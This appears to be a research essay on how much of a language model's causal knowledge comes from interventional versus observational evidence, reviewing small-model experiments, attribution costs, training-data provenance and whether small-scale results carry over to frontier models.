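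Suppose the effects fully reveal how each training value differs from the original value μ. A model that uses the effects can then predict the training values perfectly, while a model that uses only the causes does best by predicting 0.8μ, with an average squared error of 0.36μ². For predicting μ itself, however, the first model's error is 0.4μ² and the second's is 0.04μ². Training therefore favours the model that does worse on the causal question. Arpit found that real transformers behaved similarly, and that presenting the variables in causal order during training was not enough to prevent it.

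This supports the idea that next-token prediction encourages a model to use any helpful clue, causal or not, but it does not replicate the competition between observational and interventional records. No independent replication of that result appears to have been published, and *Evidence-Type Competition* is a preprint by a single author.

### Locating the effect inside the model

Xun used activation patching to find out where in the network the observational records have their effect. For worlds in which the model got the sign wrong, Xun ran it once with the true observational records and once with zeros in their place. The next step was to copy the internal activity at the positions of those records from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and measure

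R = (slope after copying − slope with true records) / (slope with zeros − slope with true records).

R is 1 if copying has the same effect as replacing the records with zeros, and 0 if it has no effect. In the main run, R was about 1 in the first four of the eight layers, between 0.81 and 0.92 in the next three, and exactly 0 in the last. Copying activity at other positions had much less effect. A second seed gave similar results.

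Xun describes this as locating the switch in the middle layers, but part of the pattern follows from how transformers work. The two prompts differ only at the positions of the observational records, so copying the activity there at the first layer is almost the same as changing the prompt. After the last layer, positions no longer exchange information, so copying activity at the records cannot affect the answer. R staying high up to the seventh layer is more informative, because it suggests that much of the records' influence reaches the answer only in the last layer.

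A search for a small group of components responsible for the effect failed. Copying the eight most promising components gave an R of 0.20 in worlds set aside for the test, which was not clearly better than copying random ones. Xun concludes that the mechanism is spread across the network, and claims only that changing the activity at these positions is enough to restore the response.

### Effects that were always positive

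The 41 correct signs with interventional prompts could also come from a bias toward answering that X raises Y. X raised Y in all 50 test worlds, so a program that ignored the records and always gave that answer would have scored 50.

Xun studied this with causal models from the CLadder benchmark, converted into the format of the invented worlds. Among 50 of these worlds with a confounder, X raised Y in 23 and lowered it in 27. The model trained on interventional prompts got the sign wrong in 24 of the 27 worlds where X lowered Y, and the model trained on mixed prompts got it wrong in 25. The effects were small, so an ideal reader of the same records would also have made mistakes, but only in 19 to 45 percent of cases.

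A straight line fitted to the predictions shows the same bias:

predicted effect = a · true effect + b

The value of b was 0.23 for the model with interventional prompts and 0.39 for the one with mixed prompts, where zero would mean no bias. Both models therefore tended to predict a positive effect even when there was none. Xun attributes this to training worlds in which the effect was always positive.

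To remove the bias, Xun retrained both models on worlds where the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. On new worlds of the same kind, the slopes from the model with interventional prompts averaged 0.74 times the true slope. Always giving a positive answer would no longer work, so this result is better evidence than the 41 correct signs were that a small model can learn to read the direction of an effect from interventional records. The model with mixed prompts scored −0.06, so it had learned nothing useful about direction.

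On the CLadder worlds, however, b stayed at about 0.21 after retraining, although Xun had predicted that it would fall to zero. The model had learned to use the records in familiar worlds but was still biased towards positive answers in unfamiliar ones, for reasons that remain unknown.

### Proportion of data and proportion of knowledge

Through passive training on reported interventions alone, a model can learn to experiment, answer counterfactual questions about a world, or infer the direction of an effect. But the proportion of interventional data in its training set is a poor measure of how much the model learns from that data.

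The 50-world comparison illustrates this, because it provides the four scores needed to calculate a share. The model without records in its prompt gave almost flat answers, so its score is roughly zero. The models given records scored 7 with observational records, 41 with interventional ones and 18 with both. The Shapley value is therefore 26 worlds for the interventional records and −8 for the observational ones, which gives shares of 144 and −44 percent. By number, the interventional share was only 33 percent, or two of the six records in a mixed prompt. The calculation is rough, because Xun trained each model separately and used different numbers of interventional records in the mixed and purely interventional prompts. It also concerns evidence in the prompt, but the proportions of each kind of evidence in the training data would not necessarily be a better guide to its influence.

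*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the effect of having more training examples is easy to misjudge, because the number of examples is confounded with other properties of the corpus. The researchers trained small models on strings from random generators. One generator produces some strings that contain only the letter a and others that contain an odd number of b's. Making the second kind more common also changes the average length of the strings, so a change in performance could come from the number of examples or from the length.

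The researchers compared two methods. In the first, they drew corpora from many generators and checked whether models did better on patterns that happened to occur more often. In the second, they fixed exactly how many times a chosen pattern occurred, without changing the mix of generators. The two methods gave different results in all three settings, and in one of them the trend reversed.

Different models can also learn different amounts from the same number of examples. As strings with an odd number of b's became more common, a transformer stopped improving, while the error of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Both networks trained on the same kind of data, so a percentage of the corpus cannot show this difference.

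None of these studies measures how the proportion of interventional evidence about a fact affects what a model stores in its weights. A researcher could measure this by giving each world a name, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did, and including a hidden confounder, as Xun did. In a single training run, some worlds would have only observational records, while in others 1, 10 or 50 percent of the records would be interventional. She would then ask the model about the effect of X in each world, with no records in the prompt.

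A researcher should vary the number of records as well as the percentage that are interventional. An ideal learner that could recognize the interventional records would need only enough of them to overcome the noise, however many observational records there were. It would learn roughly as much about the sign of the effect from 50 interventional records among 100 as from 50 among 10,000. If a real model did worse with 10,000, the observational records would be interfering with its learning from the experiments.

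## Why the measurement is out of reach for frontier models

The experiments on small models work because the researcher knows every record the model reads. Outsiders don't know this about a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time. Researchers at the company that trains it know far more, but they face problems that access to the data does not solve.

### What outsiders cannot see

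*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret. Developers who publish a model's weights often don't disclose the mix of its pretraining data. An outsider with such a model can compute the gradient for a question about hormones but has no training documents to compare it with.

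Post-training adds a second gap. To find out what a model learned from its own actions, an outsider would need the tasks, the tools' replies and the program that scored the attempts. The Qwen team describes its training data for *Qwen-AgentWorld* in some detail, but the last two training stages used only records the team had collected internally. Nobody can tell from a description whether an agent restarted a server for reasons missing from the record.

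The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary mainly covers where the content came from, such as public datasets, licensed collections, crawled websites, users and other models. The source of a text does not determine what type of evidence it rests on, because a single medical website can publish trials, cohort studies and unsupported advice.

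An outsider could instead compare many published models and check whether those trained on more trial reports answer causal questions better. König and colleagues call this the observational approach, and it has the same weaknesses as the nurses' data. The data mix alone can have thousands of components, while few training runs are fully documented. Calendar time is also a confounder, since newer models differ from older ones in architecture as well as data.

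### What retraining would cost the developer

A developer that has labelled its corpus would need to train three models to get the scores v(O), v(I) and v(both). With three random seeds for each model, that makes nine training runs. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for one run was about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, for xAI's Grok 4, and later models may have needed more. Nine runs of that size would take about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

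If a GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, one run takes roughly 350 million GPU-hours and all nine take roughly 3.1 billion. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $0.7 billion and all nine cost about $6 billion. Adding a third class for asserted causal claims would raise the number of models from three to seven and the number of runs from nine to 21.

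König and colleagues call the ideal experiment computationally prohibitive at this scale. They are judging its cost, and the largest companies could probably raise the money if they cared enough about the answer.

They could also make some of the runs shorter:

- If interventional text is 2 percent of the corpus, training on it once takes only about 10²⁵ operations. This lowers the total from 4.5 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷, but a model trained on so little text may barely learn to write.
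- A developer that only wants the loss on removal can skip the models trained on interventional text alone. It then needs six runs, and the model it already has can count as one of them.
- A developer can resume training from a checkpoint saved 90 percent of the way through. Six runs over the last tenth of the text would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, less than one full run.

The last option takes by far the least compute, but it measures only what late trial reports add to a model that has already read most of the corpus. König and colleagues call such substitutes proxy treatments, and warn that they can measure the wrong effect. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on a text several times to imitate pretraining, and so overestimate how much pretrained models memorize. Models typically forget examples from early in a single pass through the data, so the reports in the last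 tenth could seem more important than the average report.

### What a gradient estimate would cost

Influence functions don't require a second model, but they need a gradient for every document they score. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, most of them to compute gradients. Scoring the whole corpus once therefore takes about as much compute as training the model did.

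Published timings roughly support this. The table scales up three of them in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The first is the total time for Matlin and colleagues' study of social reasoning in OLMo 3, and the other two are the times Li and colleagues needed to compute and store gradients with LoRIF. The last two columns are rough extrapolations, in GPU-hours, and do not come from these researchers.

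| Starting point | Measured | OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, all 6 trillion tokens | A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 37,000 hours for 10.5 billion tokens | 21 million | 42 billion |
| LoRIF, 7 billion weights | 68 hours for at most 2.3 billion tokens | 0.18 million | 360 million |
| LoRIF, 70 billion weights | 372 hours for at most 1.9 billion tokens | 0.11 million | 230 million |

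The first row is much too high as a forecast because its 37,000 hours also covered classification and unlearning, and the compute for these would not all grow at the same rate. The LoRIF rows are probably too low. Li and colleagues cut off each example at 1,024 tokens for the smaller model and 512 for the larger, and many examples may have been shorter, which would make the true compute per token higher. Even so, the LoRIF estimates for a frontier run are close to the 350 million hours of the run itself.

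Li and colleagues say that their method makes gradient attribution "practical at frontier scale", which seems fair for storage. At the higher-quality setting, the gradients of 2.2 million examples took up 647 GiB, so those of OLMo 3's 1.26 billion unique documents would take up roughly 360 TiB, which a large laboratory can afford. But the laboratory would still have to compute the gradients once. The researchers tested the method on large models only with fine-tuning data, and they leave validation at pretraining scale to future work.

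Other software has handled large models or large datasets, but rarely both. Liu and colleagues ran attribution on models of up to 110 billion weights with only four GPUs, but each timed run covered about 260,000 tokens (512 sequences of 512 tokens). *Bergson* (2026), the paper on the library that Matlin and colleagues used, reports gradient collection times for models of up to 12 billion weights and datasets of up to 10 million tokens.

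One way to reduce the computation is to store the gradients that training computes and normally discards. *Traceprop* (2026) describes how to save compressed versions during the run, which avoids one extra pass over the data for the gradients and often a second for the curvature. Each stored gradient is labeled with the name of its source file, to which a developer could attach an evidence type. However, the developer has to decide to do this before training starts. The gradients also come from the model as it was when it trained on each document, so the scores mean something different from those computed on the finished model.

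Scoring a random sample of tokens is simpler. At LoRIF's rate for the 70-billion-weight model, scoring 10 billion tokens for a hypothetical trillion-weight model would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, fewer than Matlin and colleagues used. A frontier developer could therefore easily produce a percentage from gradients, but it would be hard to know whether that percentage was even roughly correct.

### Text written by earlier models

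A page written by a language model may report a trial correctly, but readers can seldom tell from it where the model learned the result. To label such a page, a developer has to examine the training data of the model that wrote it.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that searches papers, model descriptions and code for the models and datasets behind a release, then repeats the search for each one it finds. The paper applies it to four unusually well documented releases, including OLMo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long, and in several cases ModSleuth found a dependency that the developers had not known about.

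According to the main text of its paper, OpenAI models generated the training data for DR Tulu, a model from Ai2. The appendix also mentions records from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Anthropic does not publish its training corpus, so an outsider cannot trace the evidence further.

Suppose people wrote 70 percent of a corpus and models wrote the rest, and that 20 percent of the human text is interventional. The interventional share of the whole corpus could then be anything from 14 to 44 percent, depending on how one classifies the models' text. If the developer traced that text back to the earlier models' corpora, and people had written 70 percent of those too, 9 percent of the original corpus would remain unresolved. Another step back would leave 2.7 percent. But each step requires knowing how much of an earlier model's knowledge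 came from experiment, which is the original problem.

Better records would help when a model rewrites a known document, because the developer can store a link to the original and copy its label. But text that a model writes from its weights alone may have no single source to link to. Other developers would also have to keep records, since between 75 and 82 percent of the verified dependencies in each of the four releases came from outside the developer's organization.

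Models also affect training data when they help select pages that people wrote. The training data for SmolLM3, one of the four releases, included a collection of mathematical web pages called FineMath. A classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 selected the pages, so Llama 3 influenced what SmolLM3 was trained on. If a similar filter selected confident prose over cautious trial reports, it would change the mix of evidence, and nobody could detect the change from labels on the remaining pages.

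ModSleuth finds only declared dependencies, so the true number is probably higher. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace one model by hand and still lacked a reasonably complete list after many hours. They add that steps such as filtering and rewriting leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so these steps would be hard to recover later.

### Training stages that depend on one another

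The developers of OLMo 3 trained some versions of it in six stages: pretraining, a shorter stage on selected data, long documents, demonstrations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Dividing each stage's data into observational and interventional evidence gives 12 blocks, which can be combined in 4,096 ways. A developer could estimate the blocks' effects with far fewer training runs if they acted independently, but they probably don't.

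Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, express the problem as a *conditional data value*,

Δ_f(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ),

the change in a score f that results from a change a to the data, given the current weights θₜ, the data mixture w and the remaining training budget Bₜ. A report on a randomized trial may teach a model very little before it has learned what random assignment is, a great deal soon afterwards, and nothing new once it has read ten summaries of the same trial. The report's contribution therefore depends on when the model reads it, and a share calculated for one training schedule need not hold for another.

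Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because its data do not exist until the pretrained model acts. Suppose a developer removes debugging threads and other reports of software experiments from the pretraining data, then repeats the reinforcement learning. The new model will try different commands and see different results. The developer can train it on these or on the original model's commands and results.

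Suppose the original model solves 80 percent of the test problems. A model pretrained without the reports solves 75 percent if it learns from the original model's attempts, and 60 percent if it makes its own. Removing the reports therefore lowers the score by 5 points in the first case and 20 in the second. In causal inference, the 5 points would be a *direct effect* and the 20 a *total effect*, which also includes what the reports contributed by making the model's later experiments more useful. One could credit the remaining 15 points to pretraining, to reinforcement learning or to both, and no further measurement would settle the choice. Training on the original attempts also turns active learning into passive learning, so the 5 points may partly reflect that change.

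The results an agent sees may come from another model instead of the real world. The Qwen team used its model to simulate about 4,000 environments, in which other agents then practised. The team can also tell the simulator what to imitate, such as a computer whose disk is nearly full, so that installing a program fails. An agent that tries the installation has intervened and seen a result, but the simulator generated that result from its weights. The result is therefore interventional evidence about the simulator, and how well it reflects real computers depends on what the simulator learned from its training data.

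Scores can have the same problem. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, to judge answers that a program could not check. From its own attempts, OLMo 3 then learned which answers Qwen3-32B scored highly, and those answers may or may not be true.

### No true share to check against

A developer that has chosen a definition and produced an estimate still needs a way to check the estimate. Retraining the model would do this, but the estimate was meant to avoid retraining.

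Researchers who work with large models therefore use tests that need less computation. Retraining models of 7 and 70 billion weights on many subsets of the data would have taken Li and colleagues too much computation. Instead, they took the examples that each method ranked highest, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more probable the answer became. On the small model GPT-2, where they could also retrain, methods that did well on this test mostly did well on the retraining test too. It is unknown whether the same is true at 70 billion weights. The test also covers only the top few examples, whereas a share depends on the sum over all examples.

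In a more direct check, Li and colleagues removed one example at a time from a set of 1,024, retrained GPT-2 each time, and compared the measured effects with LoRIF's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.40. Predictions with that level of accuracy are useful for finding examples worth reading, but they are weak support for an estimate of what percentage of a model's knowledge comes from experiment.

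Unlearning is another substitute. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites evidence that suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. A lower score after unlearning therefore does not show how the model would have scored if it had never read the documents.

Matlin and colleagues also describe a case in which retraining showed that an estimate was misleading. Coalson and colleagues had used influence scores to find the documents that made a model with 160 million weights produce toxic text. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33 percent, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores did not reliably distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless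 documents. After the researchers corrected for this and suppressed about 2 percent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. They could discover the mistake because their model was small enough to retrain. With a frontier model, the original scores might well have seemed reasonable.

### What is already feasible

Fully open models are the first reason to doubt that the measurement is infeasible. Ai2 says that tracing an ability back through a whole training corpus used to happen mostly inside large laboratories that keep their data private, and that its open data let Matlin's team do it independently.

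Cost is also much less of a problem at this size. Training a model of 7 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Nine runs would take 2.3 × 10²⁴, less than half a percent of one frontier run, and would cost about $3 million at the prices assumed above. That is a lot for a university group but little for a large company or a government. The corpus would still contain text from models whose sources nobody can trace. ModSleuth found 481 dependencies behind OLMo 3, 103 of them on other models.

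A developer of a larger model could start with a single stage of training. Matlin and colleagues suggest a limited run near the end of training to test an uncertain attribution before paying for a larger run. The limited run could show whether a collection of clinical trial reports added late in training improved the model's answers about medicine, but it would not divide all of the model's knowledge between experiment and observation.

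A narrower question could make even a frontier experiment affordable, because developers train new models anyway. The experiment proposed earlier adds invented reports about 400 invented drugs. In its next training run, a developer could instead take 400 real drugs and remove existing trials, observational studies or both from the training data. With one yes-or-no question per drug, the difference between two groups of 100 drugs would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Asking more questions about each drug would narrow it somewhat.

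This extends the approach of Bordt and Pawelczyk, who tested it on models of up to 2.7 billion weights. Like theirs, it risks interference, which König and colleagues list as the main threat to experiments within a single run. Here the interference would be between related drugs. The developer would first have to find the reports with an imperfect classifier, and should restore them before releasing the model. Textbook sentences about the drugs would remain, so the scores would measure what the reports add to everything else people have written.

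### Four kinds of obstacle

Each of these obstacles would need a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Whom it stops | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: private corpora, weights, tasks and scoring programs | Outsiders | Publication, or access for an independent auditor |
| Cost: repeated full training runs | Anyone who wants an overall share for a frontier model | Several billion dollars, or a narrower question |
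| Missing labels: unknown evidence types and untraceable model-written text | Developers as well as outsiders | Large-scale labelling and better records, though some sources are probably lost for good |
| Undefined quantity: several meanings of "share", and several ways to handle later stages when earlier data change | Everyone | A choice of definition, which more data or computing power cannot make |

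The true share is unknown partly because it hasn't been precisely defined and partly because measuring it is expensive. Once a developer defines it as, say, the total effect of removing trial reports, with a fixed replacement text and a fixed set of questions, it has a true value that retraining can estimate.

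## What small-scale results can say about large models

Retraining a frontier model is expensive, so researchers would like to experiment on small models and apply the results to large ones. Whether the results carry over depends on what they want to conclude. Concluding that a transformer can learn the direction of an effect from records of interventions requires much weaker assumptions than concluding that 40 percent of a frontier model's medical knowledge comes from trials.

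### Four assumptions

König and colleagues treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference. They call everything a developer controls in training, such as the architecture, the data and the learning rate, the *recipe*, ψ. The effect of a change a to the recipe on a score y is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the score with the change, y(∅) is the score without it, and E is the average over the randomness of training. For example, ψ could be the recipe of a frontier model, a the removal of all trial reports, and y the model's accuracy on questions about treatments.

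A researcher on a small budget uses a scaled-down recipe ψ′, and often a simpler change a′ and a simpler score y′. Getting from her estimate to the effect she wants takes four assumptions, which König and colleagues name after categories from the social sciences:

- *Statistical validity*: her estimate is close to the value she would get from unlimited data.
- *Internal validity*: that value is a causal effect, and does not come from some other difference between the models she compared.
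- *External validity*: the effect is the same under the large recipe, so τ(a′, y′; ψ′) = τ(a′, y′; ψ).
- *Construct validity*: the simpler change and score stand for the original ones, so τ(a′, y′; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ).

No cheap design protects all four. The table applies the comparison by König and colleagues to evidence types.

| Design | Example | Main threat | Other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Train a small model with and without trial reports | External validity | Few, if the researcher trains enough models |
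| Substitute change or score | Fine-tune a finished model on trial reports instead of pretraining on them | Construct validity | Few |
| Observational study of published models | Check whether models trained on more trial reports answer causal questions better | Internal validity | Statistical validity, because few models are well documented, and external validity, because the result is an average over different model families |
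| Comparison within a single run | Add trial reports about some drugs but not others | Internal validity, because learning about one drug can affect answers about another | External validity, because the average effect may not hold for a particular drug |

Observational studies are also subject to selection bias. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, which makes their recipes look better than they are.

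No number of small experiments can show that a result holds for larger models without someone training a larger model and checking. Most experiments on evidence types combine a small model with simplified evidence and a simplified test, and each of these substitutes adds a reason the results might not generalize.

### Marked records and written reports

In Xun's study, an interventional record is a line of symbols that lists the variable a program set, its value, and the values the other variables then took. The vocabulary has 41 tokens. Such a record and a trial report both count as interventional evidence, but a model may not treat them alike.

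Each record explicitly marks the intervention, whereas a reader of a trial report has to infer it from words like "randomized". A record also describes one noisy outcome, so it is more like a single patient's file than the summary of a trial with 16,608 women. In the small model, four observational records outweighed two interventional ones. We can't infer from this how a language model would weigh a trial abstract against a cohort study abstract, since each abstract gives a sample size and a confidence interval.

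The test also differs from the original question because it concerns evidence in the prompt rather than in the weights. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's model stored facts in its weights, but it also learned them from explicitly marked interventions.

A researcher could come closer to real text by writing invented findings as prose. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) developed a suitable method for a different purpose. They took connected facts from the public database Wikidata, renamed the people, places and organizations consistently, and had a language model write articles from the renamed facts. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, for example, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They also produced a matching set of articles with the real names. Each set has about 1.5 million tokens and covers 161,000 facts. The difference between a model's scores on the two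 sets measures how much it gains from facts it already knew.

Researchers could use the same method to turn a real trial report into one about an invented drug, then write a second version in which the same result comes from a cohort study. But renaming the drug hides only facts tied to its name. A model that reads about a renamed hormone tablet for menopausal women could still identify the drug and recall the Women's Health Initiative.

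Xun's results may also fail to generalize to large language models, although they did carry over to somewhat larger worlds. The 25.7-million-parameter model was trained on worlds of 5 to 12 variables. Given interventional records from worlds of 13 to 16 variables, it got the sign right in 12 of the 16 worlds where it gave a readable answer. But a large language model's training data also includes explanations of confounding, many of them about hormone therapy, and the model may use these to discount a cohort study. Xun's training data contained no explanations. Post-training could change the result again, for instance by rewarding answers that give more weight to trials.

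### The same experiment with 0.93 billion parameters

Only Xun directly tests how scale affects the competition between evidence types. The larger models have 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as the original models. Xun trained one on mixed prompts and one on purely interventional prompts, and tested them on the same 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Wrong sign | Unreadable | Average slope as a fraction of the true slope |
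|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 18 | 14 | 6 | +0.01 |
| Interventional | 14 | 33 | 3 | 0 | +0.07 |

The model with mixed prompts got the sign wrong in 14 of 44 readable worlds (32 percent), compared with 3 of 50 (6 percent) for the model with interventional prompts. Xun concludes that the suppression of interventional evidence persists at this scale as a higher rate of sign errors.

Interventional prompts no longer led to more correct answers at the larger size. At the smaller size, the model with interventional prompts had given 41 correct signs and the model with mixed prompts 18. At the larger size, the two models were right about equally often, in 28 and 27 percent of worlds. The model with interventional prompts avoided wrong signs mostly by giving flat answers.

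This complicates the comparison of wrong signs, because a model that hardly responds to X can't get many signs wrong. Among the answers that weren't flat, 14 of 26 signs were wrong with mixed prompts and 3 of 17 with interventional ones. If the type of prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. The difference remains, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the original counts, and Xun reports only one model of each kind at this size.

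In the larger models, the average size of the slope, ignoring its sign, also fell from 0.46 to 0.11 of the true slope with interventional prompts and from 0.37 to 0.16 with mixed ones. Model size may not be the reason, because the learning rate and the amount of training per parameter changed too. Xun halved the learning rate for the larger models, from 0.0006 to 0.0003, and trained them for the same 20,000 steps. Developers often lower the learning rate as models grow.

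The amount of training clearly matters. In one run of the smaller model with mixed prompts, the average slope fell from 0.17 to −0.27 times the true slope over the four evaluations after step 12,000. The larger model may have been at an earlier stage of the same change. Xun leaves the cause open. Training the small model at the lower learning rate and the large one for longer would help separate the explanations.

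The small model's errors also did not predict which worlds would mislead the large one. The large model gave readable answers for 17 of the worlds that the small model got wrong. It got 6 of those wrong, and chance alone would give 5.4. The rank correlation between the two models' slopes across worlds was 0.08, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 between small models trained with different random seeds. If the same held for medical knowledge, testing a small model might show that cohort studies can outweigh trials, but not which topics, such as hormones or vitamins, a larger model would get wrong.

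### Do the effects of a data mixture carry over?

Developers face a similar problem when they choose how much web text, code or mathematics to include in a training corpus. They often test mixtures on small models, so there is much more evidence about whether those results hold for large models.

Some evidence suggests that small models can help predict the results of larger ones. *Olmix* (2026) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data mixtures. The mixtures ranked similarly in models with 15 million parameters or more and in models with a billion, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. For models with a million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model across training sets, though the smaller model took 175 times less computation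 to train. The strength of the relationship depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

*DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 corpora to test how well the smaller models predicted which corpus would be best at the largest size. Results on some benchmarks could be predicted with little compute, while results on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every scale.

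The learning rate can decide which corpus looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a version from which more duplicates had gone. On a model with 125 million parameters, the original was better at one common learning rate and the stricter version at a slightly higher one. They explain this with a single training step, which changes the test loss by approximately

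−η · g_testᵀ g + (η²/2) · gᵀ H g,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the training loss, g_test is the gradient of the test loss and H is the curvature of the test loss. At a low learning rate only the first term matters. Suppose that g_testᵀ g is 1.0 for corpus A and 0.9 for corpus B, and that gᵀ H g is 20 for A and 4 for B. A then reduces the loss more at η = 0.001, but B does at η = 0.02.

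Their remedy is to train the small model at a tiny learning rate. Its ranking of 23 datasets then correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. This supports the use of small experiments, but it also means that the changed learning rate in Xun's larger models matters.

The strongest evidence against transfer concerns facts from a small part of the corpus, and trial reports are probably such a part. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, its accuracy stayed near zero even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Models with 2.8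 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity spends it wherever it reduces the loss most, so facts that appear too rarely are not worth storing. In their theory, the frequency a fact needs is proportional to

1 / M^(α+1),

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. The measured exponent was 1.15. If that held over a wider range, a model 100 times larger could learn facts about 200 times rarer. A small model might therefore learn nothing from trial reports that a large one uses heavily, and the interventional share would rise from zero with no change in the data.

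Two other papers suggest the same conclusion. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best data mixture contained more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code as models grew. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small experiments tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models get too little training.

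The two sets of findings are compatible, because the encouraging studies mostly measure average loss or the ranking of whole corpora. Even if small models ranked corpora exactly as large ones do, the share of the score that depends on one kind of text could differ. For example, a small model might score 0.10 after training on observational text, 0.11 on interventional text and 0.50 on both, while a large one scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The order is the same, but removing the interventional text lowers the small model's score by 80 percent and the large one's by 25 percent.

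### An existence proof, a mechanism or a number

A small experiment is most reliable as an existence proof. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer answered counterfactual questions about worlds for which it had seen only data. One well-controlled success like this is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce such an ability, and nobody has to repeat it at a larger scale.

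The argument works only when the small model succeeds. A small model's failure does not show that a large one would fail, as the missing biographies illustrate. Even a success does not show how a frontier model acquired the same ability, since the larger model could have learned it from textbooks.

A small experiment can also suggest a mechanism to look for in larger models, provided researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the larger model. Competition between evidence types is easy to test because no training is needed. A researcher could write a short trial summary for each of 50 invented drugs, ask a large model whether the drug helps, and then add one, two or four summaries of cohort studies that reach the opposite conclusion. Irrelevant text of the same length would serve as a control. If the model's answers shifted from the trial results to the cohort results as more cohort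 studies were added, it would share the small model's behaviour, though perhaps for different internal reasons.

However, facts a model learned in training are harder to test this way, because leaving a cohort study out of the prompt doesn't undo the model's training on it.

Small-scale results are least reliable for extrapolating a number to large models. A power law through Xun's two average slopes for interventional prompts, 0.42 and 0.07, predicts that a model with a trillion parameters would respond with about 0.2 percent of the true slope, practically ignoring experiments. Yet Claude Opus 5, which is presumably far larger than Xun's models, predicted the results of new experiments much better when its prompt included records of earlier ones. The tasks differ, but two points from models trained with different learning rates don't justify the extrapolation anyway.

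Numerical results from small models can carry over to large ones when researchers have measured how those results change with model size. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. They also cite several reports that these scaling laws hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, and an experiment on evidence types changes that composition. No one appears to have published a scaling law for the contribution of interventional evidence.

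### A study between the two extremes

An experiment on an open model in a narrow field could reduce the gap between invented worlds and frontier models. Medicine is a suitable field because researchers have studied many treatments in both trials and cohort studies, and medical papers usually state their design. The OLMo models are a practical base because Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for inserting experiments into the continued training of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and have trained versions of OLMo 2 with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

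The researchers would first list treatments that have both trial and cohort reports in the training corpus, and label those reports by hand. They should include as many treatments as possible on which trials and cohort studies disagree, as they did about hormones and heart disease, because the model's answer then indicates which evidence influenced it. They would then assign the treatments at random to four groups, to protect internal validity, and remove the trial reports, the cohort reports, both or neither, as in the drug experiment proposed earlier.

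For each treatment, the researchers would have to remove the same amount of text whether they were removing experimental or observational reports, and replace it with reports about treatments outside the study. They should not repeat the remaining reports to fill the gap, because repetition could hide the loss. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, discarding half of a set of Wikipedia biographies while keeping their total share of the text at 10 percent quadrupled the number of facts a model learned, because each remaining biography appeared more often.

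Textbooks and news articles would still mention the real treatments, so the researchers could add invented drugs using the renaming method from *SynthWorlds*. With 1,000 invented drugs in each group and one yes-or-no question per drug, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of at most 4.4 percentage points. Varying how often each drug appears would reveal any threshold below which a model learns nothing. The researchers could also test attribution methods against the known answer that the invented reports provide, much as Yu and colleagues did with invented facts in a 4-billion-parameter model. If the influence scores for the reports added up to a different share from the one measured by removing the reports, the scores would be wrong.

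The researchers could test whether the result depends on scale by training models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, adjusting the learning rate by a fixed rule. They would then publish a prediction for a 7-billion-parameter model before training it. They could also give every model the same short post-training and repeat the questions to see whether the differences between the groups remain.

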